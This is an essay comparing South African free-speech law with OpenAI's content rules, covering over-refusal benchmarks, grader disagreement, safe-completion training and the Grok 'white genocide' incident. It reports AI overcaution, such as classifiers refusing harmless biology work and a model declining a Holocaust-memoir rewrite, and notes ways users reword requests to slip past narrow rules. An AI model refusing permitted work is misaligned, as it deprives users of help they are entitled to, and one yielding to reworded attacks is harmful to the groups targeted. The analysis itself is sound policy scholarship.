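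A rule's group did not determine its level of authority. The rules on hatred and extremism were root rules, so no business could switch them off, although a request made for teaching could fall outside them. The rule on erotica was a system-level rule, and the rule on abusing individuals was a user-level default.

### The exclusions beside OpenAI's rules

| Section 16(2) | Nearest OpenAI rule, October 2025 | How it differed | Exceptions |
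|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda for war | None by name | Narrower | Not needed |
| Incitement of imminent violence | No encouraging or helping with illicit behaviour (root) | The conduct need not be violent, serious or imminent | Neutral facts about the conduct and its consequences |
| Incitement of imminent violence | No praise, endorsement or aid for extremist agendas that promote violence (root) | Praise was enough | Factual or critical treatment in news, history or education |
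| Advocacy of hatred that incites harm | No hateful content aimed at protected groups (root) | An insult was enough | Critical, analytical or educational use; work on the user's own text |
| Race, ethnicity, gender, religion | Race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." | An open list | Insults about other traits, if the user asked for them |

### Insults and the open list

OpenAI's rule on hatred covered slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". This wording includes words that merely humiliate or offend a group, which the definition Majiedt used in *Qwelane* excludes. "Insults" is also vague, much as "hurtful" was in the Equality Act, so two graders can easily disagree about whether a joke about Methodists is an insult.

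In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a list of all the reasons for putting Christians into camps, and the model should decline. Such a list would fall within the South African exclusion, or very near it, because religion is a listed ground and the list would advocate locking up innocent people for their faith.

South Africa's clause would not cover most of the other examples. In one, a pupil who taunts a gay schoolmate has run out of ideas and asks for more. The clause omits sexual orientation, and a taunt need not incite anyone. A developer could still easily justify refusing, because the user has said that he is bullying a particular child, but that reason has nothing to do with protected groups and would apply equally to taunts about a child's height. OpenAI's general rule against abuse was only a default that a user could lift, so graders would have needed some other rule to justify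 refusing the taunts about height. A separate category for bullying would cover both cases.

In another pair of examples, a user asks for an advertisement for a flatmate. The model should write it as requested if the user wants to exclude parents, but should write it without the condition if the user wants to exclude white people. OpenAI explained that a racial exclusion would be discriminatory, which is true, but the advertisement contains no insult and needn't express hatred. Filing discrimination under hatred makes the heading less informative, and a grader who learned the rule from this example might reasonably mark down other text that merely treats groups differently.

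The rule listed race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc.". This avoids the main gap in the South African list, but whoever applies the rule must decide what else belongs on it. The Equality Act is also open-ended, but it gives judges a test for adding a ground. With only "etc." as guidance, one grader might add caste and another political belief, and both could claim to be following the text.

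OpenAI allowed models to depict hateful content "from an objective point of view" for critical, analytical or educational purposes, provided they did not endorse it. For example, if a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful, the model should quote a real line, label it as extremist propaganda and explain how it dehumanises people. Giving the same line with only a note that it was a common slogan in the 1930s would break the rule. If asked for the calm essay arguing that one race is less intelligent than another, a model would probably explain the claims and their history but not write the one-sided version, assuming that graders considered the essay demeaning.

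These purposes do not include art. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore made an exception for artistic contexts, but its rule on hatred did not name one. If a novelist writes racist dialogue for a racist foreman, the dialogue is not criticism, teaching or objective discussion. Sympathetic graders could treat it as a depiction and allow it, but the novelist could not be sure of that beforehand. The Equality Act, the 2023 hate speech statute and the broadcasting code all explicitly exempt genuine art, and OpenAI could have done so in a few words.

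The rule did allow attacks on ideas and practices. OpenAI wanted its models to write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The approved answer ended with a disclaimer that it did not condemn any religion or group, which a campaigner who had asked for a forceful paragraph would probably delete.

### Encouraging crime and praising extremists

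OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour barred a model from encouraging such behaviour, giving instructions for it, or improving a user's plan for it. The rule did not limit "illicit" to violent or serious conduct, so it was too broad in the same way as the apartheid-era ban on inciting "any offence". Taken literally, OpenAI's rule would stop a model from drafting a leaflet that urges motorists not to pay road tolls.

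"Illicit" is also less certain than "offence". A court can look up whether something is a crime, but people use "illicit" for conduct that is merely improper, and something that is a crime in one country may be legal in another. OpenAI did allow neutral information about the conduct and its likely consequences, so a model could explain the penalties to the motorists.

Two of the examples under this rule involve the same calculation. The model should refuse when a user asks for help building a spherical bomb and wants its volume to know how much explosive to buy, but it should answer when a user simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius. OpenAI explained that helping a user who has revealed an illicit purpose would amount to endorsing that purpose, even if the model would give anyone else the same information.

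This reason does not fit the limitation test very well. Any school textbook has the formula for the volume of a sphere, so refusing to give it will not stop a bombing, and a restriction that does nothing for its purpose is hard to call proportionate. Yet the refusal seems right. If a customer tells a shopkeeper that he wants a hammer to kill his wife, the shopkeeper should refuse to take part by selling it, even if the customer can buy one next door. South African courts ask whether the state may restrict other people's expression, so they have had little reason to consider an objection to taking part. A developer may need that objection for its model's own conduct, but the five factors in section 36 don't include it.

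OpenAI also told its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If the purpose was unclear and no other rule applied, the model should usually assume good intent and answer. This means a criminal who hides their purpose is more likely to get an answer than one who reveals it. Questioning everyone would not help much, because careful criminals would lie and honest users would have to explain themselves.

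For information that is dangerous in anyone's hands, OpenAI's rule ignored the user's purpose. A model could describe methamphetamine, its chemical components and its dangers, but could not give a recipe with quantities, temperatures and times, even to a historian. The rule is close to what a drafter would get by applying the limitation test, because it withholds the harmful details and leaves the general account available.

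The rule on extremism covered praise and endorsement as well as aid. Praise for a past attack is not usually incitement, so the rule went further than the clause. OpenAI's main example is a clear case, a request for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS. The model should refuse to write it, even with a disclaimer, and should offer instead to explain how such pamphlets work or how to recognize someone who is being persuaded by them.

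The outcome then depends on the word "extremist", which the rule did not define. Suppose a user asks for a new verse for "Dubula ibhunu" that honours the guerrillas who fought apartheid. The verse would praise people who used violence for a political end. A grader in another country who knew only the song's English title might group them with ISIS, which would probably surprise most South Africans. The judges in the song case had help from an expert on political song. A drafter could reduce the problem by limiting the rule to praise for attacks on civilians, or by listing the organisations it covers and updating the list.

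### Speeches for war

None of OpenAI's rules on what to decline named propaganda for war. The red-line principles rule out facilitating war crimes and genocide, but a government can start a war of conquest without either. OpenAI allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience on any subject, so a user who asked for a speech urging the government to seize a neighbour's oilfields might well have got one. A cautious grader could object that invading a neighbour is illicit, but it would be odd for a rule that most people would associate with drug dealing and fraud to decide how a model handled speeches about war.

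The omission is defensible. Whether to go to war is among the most important questions a democracy debates, and a model that wrote only for the side against would distort the debate. A developer that borrowed section 16(2)(a) would also have to decide which wars count as self-defence. But OpenAI probably did not make the omission for these reasons, or at least it did not publish such an argument with its rules.

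### Persuasion aimed at a group

OpenAI's restriction on targeted political messages has no counterpart in section 16(2). The restriction barred models from producing content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular people or demographic groups. It allowed a speech on why a candidate was the best choice, but not a letter urging 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, or a series of posts that played on young British adults' economic worries to stir anti-government feeling.

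A South African court would regard this as a restriction on political speech, which it protects more strongly than most speech, and would want a weighty reason for it. OpenAI gave such a reason when it said that models were becoming more persuasive and that it was being cautious while it looked for ways to allow more. The concern is real because a campaign could use a persuasive model to write a different letter to every voter, and no opponent would see enough of the letters to reply.

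The rule as written covered much more than that danger. Campaigns have always written leaflets for pensioners, farmers or nurses, and telling nurses what a party would do about their pay is not manipulation. The word "manipulate" might have exempted such leaflets, but the letter in OpenAI's example broke the rule just by trying to "convince" men of a certain age and race. The danger seems to come from scale and secrecy, so a narrower rule could have covered messages tailored to individuals in bulk, or letters like the one in another example, which plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

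In the hardest example, a father of two describes himself, names the candidate he is leaning towards and asks the model to change his mind. He wants the persuasion, and it concerns only his own vote. OpenAI still told the model to give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests, without tailored persuasion, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Langa accepted a similar argument about false claims in *De Reuck*, but that case concerned protecting children, and the expression had little value. In OpenAI's example, the expression is political and the user loses something he asked for. OpenAI reduced that loss by also treating a flat refusal as a mistake.

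### Rules that depend on age

The *Print Media* case showed that a restriction on everyone is hard to defend under the limitation test if restricting only children would be enough. In 2025, OpenAI still had its models decline to produce most erotica for all users, but was exploring how to allow it for adults while keeping a firm ban on sexual deepfakes and revenge pornography.

In December 2025, according to the release notes, OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, a model should refuse violent or sexualised role-play in which the user plays a character, and should decline to help conceal dangerous behaviour. They do not affect an adult who wants to play a gangster in a crime story. The principles work only as well as the developer can tell minors from adults, and an error would leave a minor unprotected or restrict an adult unnecessarily. As written,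 though, they are more proportionate than one rule for both groups.

### Text the user already has

OpenAI's widest exception covered text supplied by users. A model could translate, summarise, classify or correct the grammar of restricted or sensitive material, provided it added nothing harmful of its own. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has a text gains little ability to do harm when a model reformats it, and that many simpler tools can do the same job. Moderators need this exception, as does someone who receives a threatening letter in a language they can't read.

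The exception did not override rules outside those two groups. If a user pasted in a leaflet telling residents to burn down a mosque and asked a model to fix the grammar, the ban on encouraging illicit behaviour would still apply. If the leaflet only called the worshippers vermin, the exception seems to have allowed the model to correct it.

The argument that the user already has the text holds for correcting spelling but is weaker for translation. A good isiZulu translation of a hateful English leaflet lets the user reach a new audience, perhaps one that lives next to the people the leaflet describes. The same exception covers a moderator who needs to understand the leaflet and an author who wants to spread it, and their requests may be identical. OpenAI left such misuse mainly to controls outside the model, such as monitoring accounts for unusual activity, because a model often has too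 little context to tell the two users apart.

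## The case for narrow categories, and the case against

OpenAI's 2025 rules on insults and on encouraging crime covered far more than the South African exclusions do. The argument against such wide rules rests on four claims, for which the evidence is uneven. Broad rules block many acceptable requests along with the harmful ones. Vague rules produce different results depending on who applies them. Both faults do more harm when a single policy governs millions of conversations. A drafter can reduce both by naming the harm the rule should prevent.

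### A base-rate calculation

Most people who mention a dangerous subject to a model mean no harm, so even a rule that rarely blocks a harmless request can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 requests for text that urges people to attack a religious group. A broad rule prohibits "content about violence against religious groups", while a narrow rule prohibits "text that urges people to attack a religious group". The table uses invented numbers.

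| Invented figures | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 0.05% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 20,000 | 500 |
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one | about 211 | about 6 |

Under the broad rule, the model refuses to help pupils studying pogroms, reporters covering an attack, and worshippers asking how to protect their building. The narrow rule blocks a few people by mistake, such as a historian quoting a violent sermon.

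The narrow rule looks far better on the last line, but it lets through 20 harmful requests, while the broad rule lets through only 5. A developer choosing between them should weigh the 15 additional harmful requests that the broad rule stops against the 19,500 additional legitimate ones it refuses, or 1,300 for each harmful request stopped. Stopping one more leaflet that the user could have written alone hardly justifies refusing 1,300 legitimate requests, but stopping a request for help making a pathogen that could kill thousands might.

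The result also depends on how common harmful requests are. With 1,000 of them instead of 100, the broad rule would turn away 130 more legitimate users for each extra harmful request it stopped. A developer can therefore apply a broader rule only to the users most likely to cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes something like this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is fair only if the flags are accurate, because a wrongly flagged chemist gets a worse product and may never learn why.

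Scale matters less than the argument implies. Ten times as many conversations means ten times as many requests wrongly blocked and ten times as many harmful ones stopped, so the ratio stays the same. The main problem is that a single policy applied so widely repeats the same mistakes everywhere. A writer rejected by one newspaper editor can try another with different tastes, but a widely used model will tend to refuse the same kind of request whoever makes it, so the user's only alternative is a different model.

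### Refusals of harmless requests

At least in biology, refusal rates can vary enormously between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about designing proteins. The questions came in groups of three, which posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous disease organism, and one from a toxin or an organism under the tightest controls. Each model answered every question five times, and three other models classified the answers. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even a separate set of 15 questions that any model should refuse.

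Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling risky questions from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors at telling the two apart, and it was no better at spotting risky questions.

The test is also weak because it sorts questions by organism or toxin, not by what someone could do with the answer. A protein that binds to a toxin may be a step towards an antidote, so a model that refuses to help design that protein gets credit for caution when it may only be holding up medical research.

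Weidener and colleagues also describe two earlier tests. XSTest used 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, much as a question about killing a frozen computer program resembles one about murder. OR-Bench expanded this to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that safer models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that models available in August 2026 rarely failed the classic tests of this kind.

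Developers also report low rates of over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still responding safely to most harmful requests. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in both respects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Better training can therefore reduce both over-refusal and unsafe responses, so the trade-off that OR-Bench found between them is not fixed.

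A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely over-refused, but also that they gave some worse responses in discussions of suicide and self-harm.

When many harmless requests still fail, the cause is often a broad filter the developer chose. Anthropic released Fable 5 with biology and cybersecurity classifiers that passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw the older model take over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Yet Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no handover in more than 95% of sessions.

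These figures are compatible because most people never ask a model about biology. A broad filter can seem to do little harm when a developer averages its effects over all users, even though it makes the model nearly useless to one profession. A developer should therefore measure the harm to people who work on the subject.

By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1 but still expected its classifiers to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". The case for this breadth is reasonable because a missed request could contribute to a serious attack, while a blocked user can still get an answer from another capable model.

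These tests measure what a model and its filters do, which depends on training and the thresholds the developer sets as well as on the wording of a rule, so none of them isolates the effect of the wording.

### Vague policies, fewer refusals

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, has compared companies' policies with their models' behaviour. In February 2024 it examined six chatbots and found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions. When it updated the work in April 2025, it found some models more open.

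*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), the think tank's later and larger audit, reviewed the policies of eight companies and tested one model from each with 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as human rights and elections. The rules on hate speech and disinformation were still generally vague and did not clearly state their purpose, but outright refusals had become rare. Grok 4 got a perfect score on the prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused to respond.

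Refusals fell a long way while the wording stayed vague, so vague wording was probably not their main cause. The companies had probably changed how they trained their models more than they had changed their written rules. The audit therefore gives only weak support to the claim that vague rules make models refuse acceptable requests. It also used only 64 prompts per model, too few to show much about less prominent subjects.

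The audit better illustrates another problem with vague rules, which is that users cannot rely on them. A company can enforce a vague rule loosely one year and strictly the next without changing its wording. Most of the models in the audit were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post for the user to publish. This may be justified, since a post is closer to reaching an audience, but a user who has read only that the policy forbids "hateful content" could not predict it.

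### Graders who disagree

Having several models apply the same rule tests vagueness more directly. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Five other models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

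The judges disagreed in over 85% of cases when applying a rule that every response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The rule is hard to apply to a response like a soup recipe, which doesn't violate anyone's equality but doesn't clearly recognise it either.

He and colleagues then used a model to reword five of the rules that caused the most disagreement. One had required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required only that they not "promote or condone" these things, so the soup recipe complies and a grader has something definite to look for. Disagreement over this rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where zero means complete agreement, and it also fell sharply for the other four.

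This is good evidence that small changes of wording matter, but it doesn't show that a rule has to be narrow to be clear. Another of the five rules changed from "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The new version is hardly narrower, yet disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Graders can also agree on a meaning that the drafter never intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In this part of the experiment, He and colleagues used a single model for all the grading and told it to read the rules in twelve different ways, so independent graders might agree less.

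The five judges in the main experiment tended to read rules broadly when they had no instructions on how to interpret them. A drafter who doesn't specify a rule's scope will therefore often get a wider rule than intended. There were exceptions, including a rule against toxicity and racism, which most of the judges read narrowly.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied a specification in use, OpenAI's Model Spec as it stood in 2025. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from twelve models. Three models then judged samples of the answers from the five OpenAI models against the specification.

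All five of OpenAI's models broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where their answers were similar. When several very different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. Agreement among the three judges was also only 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One judge objected to 48% of the answers, while the other two objected to about 36%.

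In one case, a user asked an OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis for friends, and the model declined. One judge approved of the refusal because the specification lets a model push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Another thought the refusal broke the specification because it allows users to have their own material transformed. The specification contained both rules, so the judges disagreed about which one should take priority.

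Narrowly worded rules conflict less often because they overlap less. But a specification also needs an order in which to apply its rules, as South African judges have for sections 16(2) and 36.

Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users run into these problems, but they do show where a drafter should look for them. A drafter can have several graders apply a draft category and then read the cases they disagree on. This takes little effort and can reveal a phrase like the Equality Act's "hurtful" before the category is adopted.

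### A clear rule that was too broad

On 26 May 2016 the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the public broadcaster, said it would stop showing footage of people burning schools and other public institutions. Such fires had become common in protests over poor public services, and the SABC thought the coverage might encourage other communities to copy them. Newsroom staff would have had little trouble telling which pictures the rule covered.

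Three civil society organisations complained about the SABC's ban to ICASA, the broadcasting regulator. At the hearing, the SABC's lawyer conceded that he had no expert evidence that cameras or footage promoted violence, but said the link was common sense. He also argued that the ban protected children and journalists, although the announcement had not mentioned either.

Mohlaloga (2016), then ICASA's acting chairperson, announced in July that the SABC's ban was invalid. The regulator's complaints committee had found that the SABC could limit particular violent pictures under the broadcasting code, which covers how a programme presents violence, but had no power to ban an entire category of material in advance. The committee compared the policy to the apartheid-era ban on quoting certain people, which had applied even when their words were not political.

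The SABC was worried about an effect but mistakenly banned a subject. A rule against footage that glorifies arson would have addressed copycat fires and still let viewers see what was happening in their country. A refusal category for "content about riots" also bans a subject, and clearer wording would not fix that.

In *De Reuck*, the Constitutional Court accepted common sense in place of research, but that case concerned images of child abuse, which the court considered of little value. News about burning schools is much more valuable, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence before suppressing it. A developer could likewise accept a plausible guess about harm as a reason to refuse a pamphlet recruiting arsonists, but ask for stronger evidence before refusing an account of a riot.

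The ruling rested on the SABC's duties under its licence and the Broadcasting Act, so it doesn't settle what a private company may do. The committee also quoted an earlier judgment that allows a private broadcaster to take political sides freely.

### What narrow rules let through

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a thief from a particular immigrant group, then over the next month asks for sixty more about the group, each involving a different crime. None of the stories urges anyone to do anything, and a novelist might have good reason to want any one of them. Presented together as local news, they could turn a town against that group. A narrow rule that a model applies to one request at a time will miss this, just as it may miss a leaflet asking residents to "clear the weeds from Station Road" if the model doesn't know who lives there.

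OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra for a similar problem with self-harm and violence. In these tests, signs that the user may intend harm typically emerge only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and found that Astra did much better than its predecessor. The rule can then stay narrow while the model uses more evidence to determine whether it applies.

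This would help with the leaflet if the user had earlier complained about the families on Station Road. It wouldn't help with the stories, because a rule about incitement doesn't cover stereotypes, however many there are. It also requires the company to track what people said in earlier conversations, which is a serious intrusion.

People can also use a published narrow rule to work out how to get around it. A user who cannot get a leaflet calling for an attack on a mosque might ask for one that gives the address, prayer times and a list of grievances, with no call to act. A broader rule would catch more of these attempts.

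A vaguer rule might not deter people from misusing an AI model. Fear of prison may keep people well away from anything a vague law might cover, but a user who risks only a refusal can reword the request and try again, unless the company suspends people who keep trying. Vagueness is therefore more likely to discourage honest users, who give up after the first refusal.

Open-ended rules can cover dangers their drafters did not foresee. He et al. accept this, but they point out that legal systems have appeals and precedents to constrain how such rules are interpreted, and that AI training has no comparable safeguards.

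The closed list in section 16(2)(c) also leaves many groups unprotected, but a narrow rule doesn't need a list. A rule against urging people to attack others can protect everybody. A list becomes useful when the rule also covers contempt or insults, because without one the rule would forbid insulting football clubs and landlords. A developer can therefore define the forbidden conduct narrowly and still protect people the South African drafters left out.

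### Declining is milder than punishing

Someone wrongly convicted of incitement may go to prison, whereas someone a model wrongly refuses usually loses a few minutes. Because a wrongful refusal does less harm, a company can reasonably accept more mistakes and draw its categories more widely than a criminal law does.

How widely a model should refuse depends on what the refusal does to the user. Weidener and colleagues point out that laboratories now use models to run long sequences of research steps, and a refusal at any step can stop the whole job. For a researcher who has built a project around one model, switching to another may take weeks.

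The objection is still sound, and it suggests that a category can be broader when the response is milder. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a harmless biology question, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than if the user got nothing. A broad category might also trigger a second check by a more careful classifier. Refusing to answer needs a narrower category, and closing someone's account or reporting them to the police needs a narrower one still. Section 36 supports this approach because it requires judges to consider how far a restriction goes.

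### Judging the answer instead of the request

Some developers now try to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to what a request implied about the user's intentions, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave technical details for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request looked like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

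The newer method rewards the model according to its answer. The reward is the product of two scores, one from 0 to 1 for how well the answer complies with the safety policy and another for how helpful it is. In an invented example, a dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1, while a safe general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows, and to offer alternatives when it cannot do what the user asked.

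Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged the new method's answers safe 90% of the time, against 87% for the refusal method. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal method's in 30%, with the rest tied.

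GPT-5's mistakes were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, about 15% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's, although the two models differed in many other ways.

On malicious requests, an automated grader scored the new method more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. This headline gain is less impressive than it looks, because a bare refusal received the lowest mark and a response with safety advice received a higher one, so the model could gain a point just by adding such advice to its refusals. The new method also did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

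OpenAI has since made the rate of safe completions its main measure in these tests for GPT-6 Astra. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a way to make refusals more informative without changing which requests the model refuses.

Safe completions still depend on written categories. Each training prompt about a sensitive subject belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and a specification for that category defines which answers are safe. OpenAI did change the test for illicit behaviour, from whether the user wanted "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing to whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation" by making a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore summarise the well-known methods of car thieves but not explain how to steal a particular car.

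This is a good example of naming the harm, and it probably explains some of the improvement. But graders can disagree about what is "meaningful", just as judges can disagree about which offences are "serious". A stated plan to do harm still leads to a refusal, as it did with the spherical bomb.

The method works best for instructions, because a model can often leave out the dangerous details and keep the rest. A leaflet calling for an attack on a mosque can't be made safe this way, because its purpose is to call for the attack. A model can offer to write about a planning dispute over the mosque instead, but someone must first decide when criticism of the mosque becomes a call to attack it.

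## Where generation differs from speech

In most of the South African cases, somebody had already spoken publicly, in a radio interview, a speech at a rally or a newspaper column. When a user asks a model for a leaflet, nobody has read it yet, and perhaps only the user ever will. The elements of section 16(2) therefore don't apply to generation in a straightforward way. Some differences are reasons to refuse less than the clause suggests, and others are reasons to refuse more.

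### A private reply and a public draft

South African hate speech law does not cover private conversation. In *Qwelane* (reproduced by Politicsweb), Justice Majiedt had to interpret the word "communicate" in section 10(1) of the Equality Act. The section's other verbs, "publish", "propagate" and "advocate", all involve some public dissemination, but "communicate" can also describe private talk, such as a conversation over dinner.

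Majiedt read the word narrowly in paragraphs 116 to 119. The section requires an intention to promote or propagate hatred, which he thought did not fit private talk. He also thought the law should leave alone a personal sphere that includes people's most private communications. Finally, he relied on the ban's purpose. Hateful words in public lower a group's standing and leave its members less sure that others will accept them, and he thought most private conversations were unlikely to do that.

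A user who asks a model for a tasteless joke at home and shows it to nobody is much like someone talking to a friend. The joke cannot lower anyone's standing in the community, which is a reason to answer. A developer may still not want its product to vilify people, but it would need to justify the refusal on grounds other than the effect on the public.

Many requests, though, are for text that the user means others to read. A request for "a post for our residents' group about the Somali shopkeepers" is a request for public expression, even though only the user sees the first draft. A model can often recognise this from the format or a named audience, but sometimes there is no such sign, and a user may publish what looked like a private rant. Judging a text by its apparent use is still more sensible than treating every reply as a publication, which would lead a developer to refuse far too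 much, or treating every reply as private, which would supply propaganda to anyone who asked for it.

The private-conversation passage is also only about hate speech. Privacy is no reason for a model to be lenient about encouraging violence. Someone who quietly tries to hire a killer has still incited murder, and a user whom a model encourages to attack his neighbour may do it. Imminence may even be easier to judge in a conversation than in a leaflet, because the user may have said where he is and what he is holding.

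### Stopping text before anyone reads it

A model's refusal comes before publication, so it resembles prior restraint, which the Constitutional Court examined at length in *Print Media South Africa v Minister of Home Affairs* (2012).

Amendments to the Films and Publications Act in 2009 required publishers to submit certain material to the Film and Publication Board before distributing it. One category was anything containing "sexual conduct" that showed disrespect for human dignity, degraded a person or incited harm. The Board could ban, restrict or clear the material. A publisher who failed to submit something in this category could go to prison for up to five years, even if the Board would have cleared it. Newspapers that followed the press code were exempt, but magazines that followed the same code were not. The Court found that distinction irrational and extended the exemption to magazines.

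The two press organisations that brought the case mainly attacked the wording. They complained that "contains" covered mainstream articles of obvious public interest, and the High Court had replaced it with "advocates or promotes". A free-expression group that joined as a friend of the court argued more broadly that the government had offered no justification for compulsory submission. Justice Skweyiya, writing for eight of the eleven judges, decided the case on that broader ground. He removed the requirement to submit sexual content altogether because better wording would not have fixed it.

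Skweyiya accepted that protecting children, stopping child pornography and informing buyers were important aims. He objected to the method, which took the decision to publish away from the publisher and gave it to officials. The publisher had to justify the work before anyone could read it. Drawing on academic writers, Skweyiya reasoned that officials restrict more when they can act in advance, because this takes less work than finding and prosecuting unlawful publications later, and because classifying material is their job. The public cannot comment on a work it never sees. The Act also set no time limit, so news could become outdated while its publisher waited.

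One of the milder options was an interdict, a court order forbidding a particular publication, which the applicant would have to prove was needed. A publisher in doubt could also ask the Board for an opinion. Skweyiya conceded that interdicts work only when someone knows about the material beforehand, so they would stop less material than compulsory submission would. He thought the law should mainly encourage people to behave lawfully, and that publishers who went ahead without advice should bear the risk.

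Justice Van der Westhuizen, writing for the other three judges, agreed with the result but thought the majority should also have dealt with vagueness. For example, a report of a bestiality trial that named the accused might "contain" sexual conduct and "degrade" a person, and publishers might have to submit sex education books too. He saw no reason why a judge would apply such words better than an official, so moving the decision to a court would not help unless the criteria changed.

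Several of Skweyiya's points apply to an AI developer. Refusing does the developer little harm, whereas one notorious answer can do it a great deal, so it also has an incentive to refuse too much. Outsiders cannot read text that a model did not write, so they cannot easily tell whether the refusal was right. A user who disagrees has to justify the request. These are all reasons to keep the categories narrow. Van der Westhuizen's point also applies, because sending refused requests to a human reviewer will not help much if the reviewer has to apply the same vague rule.

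A model's refusal is a weak form of prior restraint, because the developer withholds its help without forbidding publication. A refusal comes closer to prior restraint when the user cannot produce the work any other way, as with a campaigner who needs a cartoon but cannot draw.

Imminence is harder for a model to judge than it was for the Board, which dealt with finished works from known publishers. A model has only a request, so it cannot tell whether the violence a leaflet calls for is an hour away or the leaflet is a prop for a play. If it had to establish imminence before refusing, it could hardly ever refuse to write a leaflet telling residents to burn down a hostel. This is a good reason to drop imminence as a condition for refusal when a text plainly calls for violence against real people. Few users have an honest need for a ready-to-print call to burn a real building. When the text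 is ambiguous, uncertainty about timing favours answering, because the police, the courts and social networks can still act once they know who is reading it and when.

*Print Media* also gives some support for treating excluded expression more strictly. The Court left in place the duty to submit publications that advocated propaganda for war, incited violence, or advocated hatred that incites harm. But that part of the Act was not at issue, so the Court did not endorse it after hearing argument. Skweyiya described these categories as reflecting the constitutional exclusions, but they were wider, because the violence did not have to be imminent and the hatred could be based on any group characteristic.

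The voluntary opinion has a useful counterpart in AI. If a tenant asks for help with an angry letter to his landlord, the model can write it, point out that one sentence might count as a threat, and let him decide whether to keep it.

### Who is speaking

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X, such as one about a baseball player's pay, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Many of the replies also mentioned "Kill the Boer". The claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide is false, but some of the replies described it as disputed. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

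It is hard to say who was speaking. The users had not asked for these claims, and xAI disowned them, although the instruction that prompted them was in its own system. Whoever changed that instruction chose the subject but did not write the replies.

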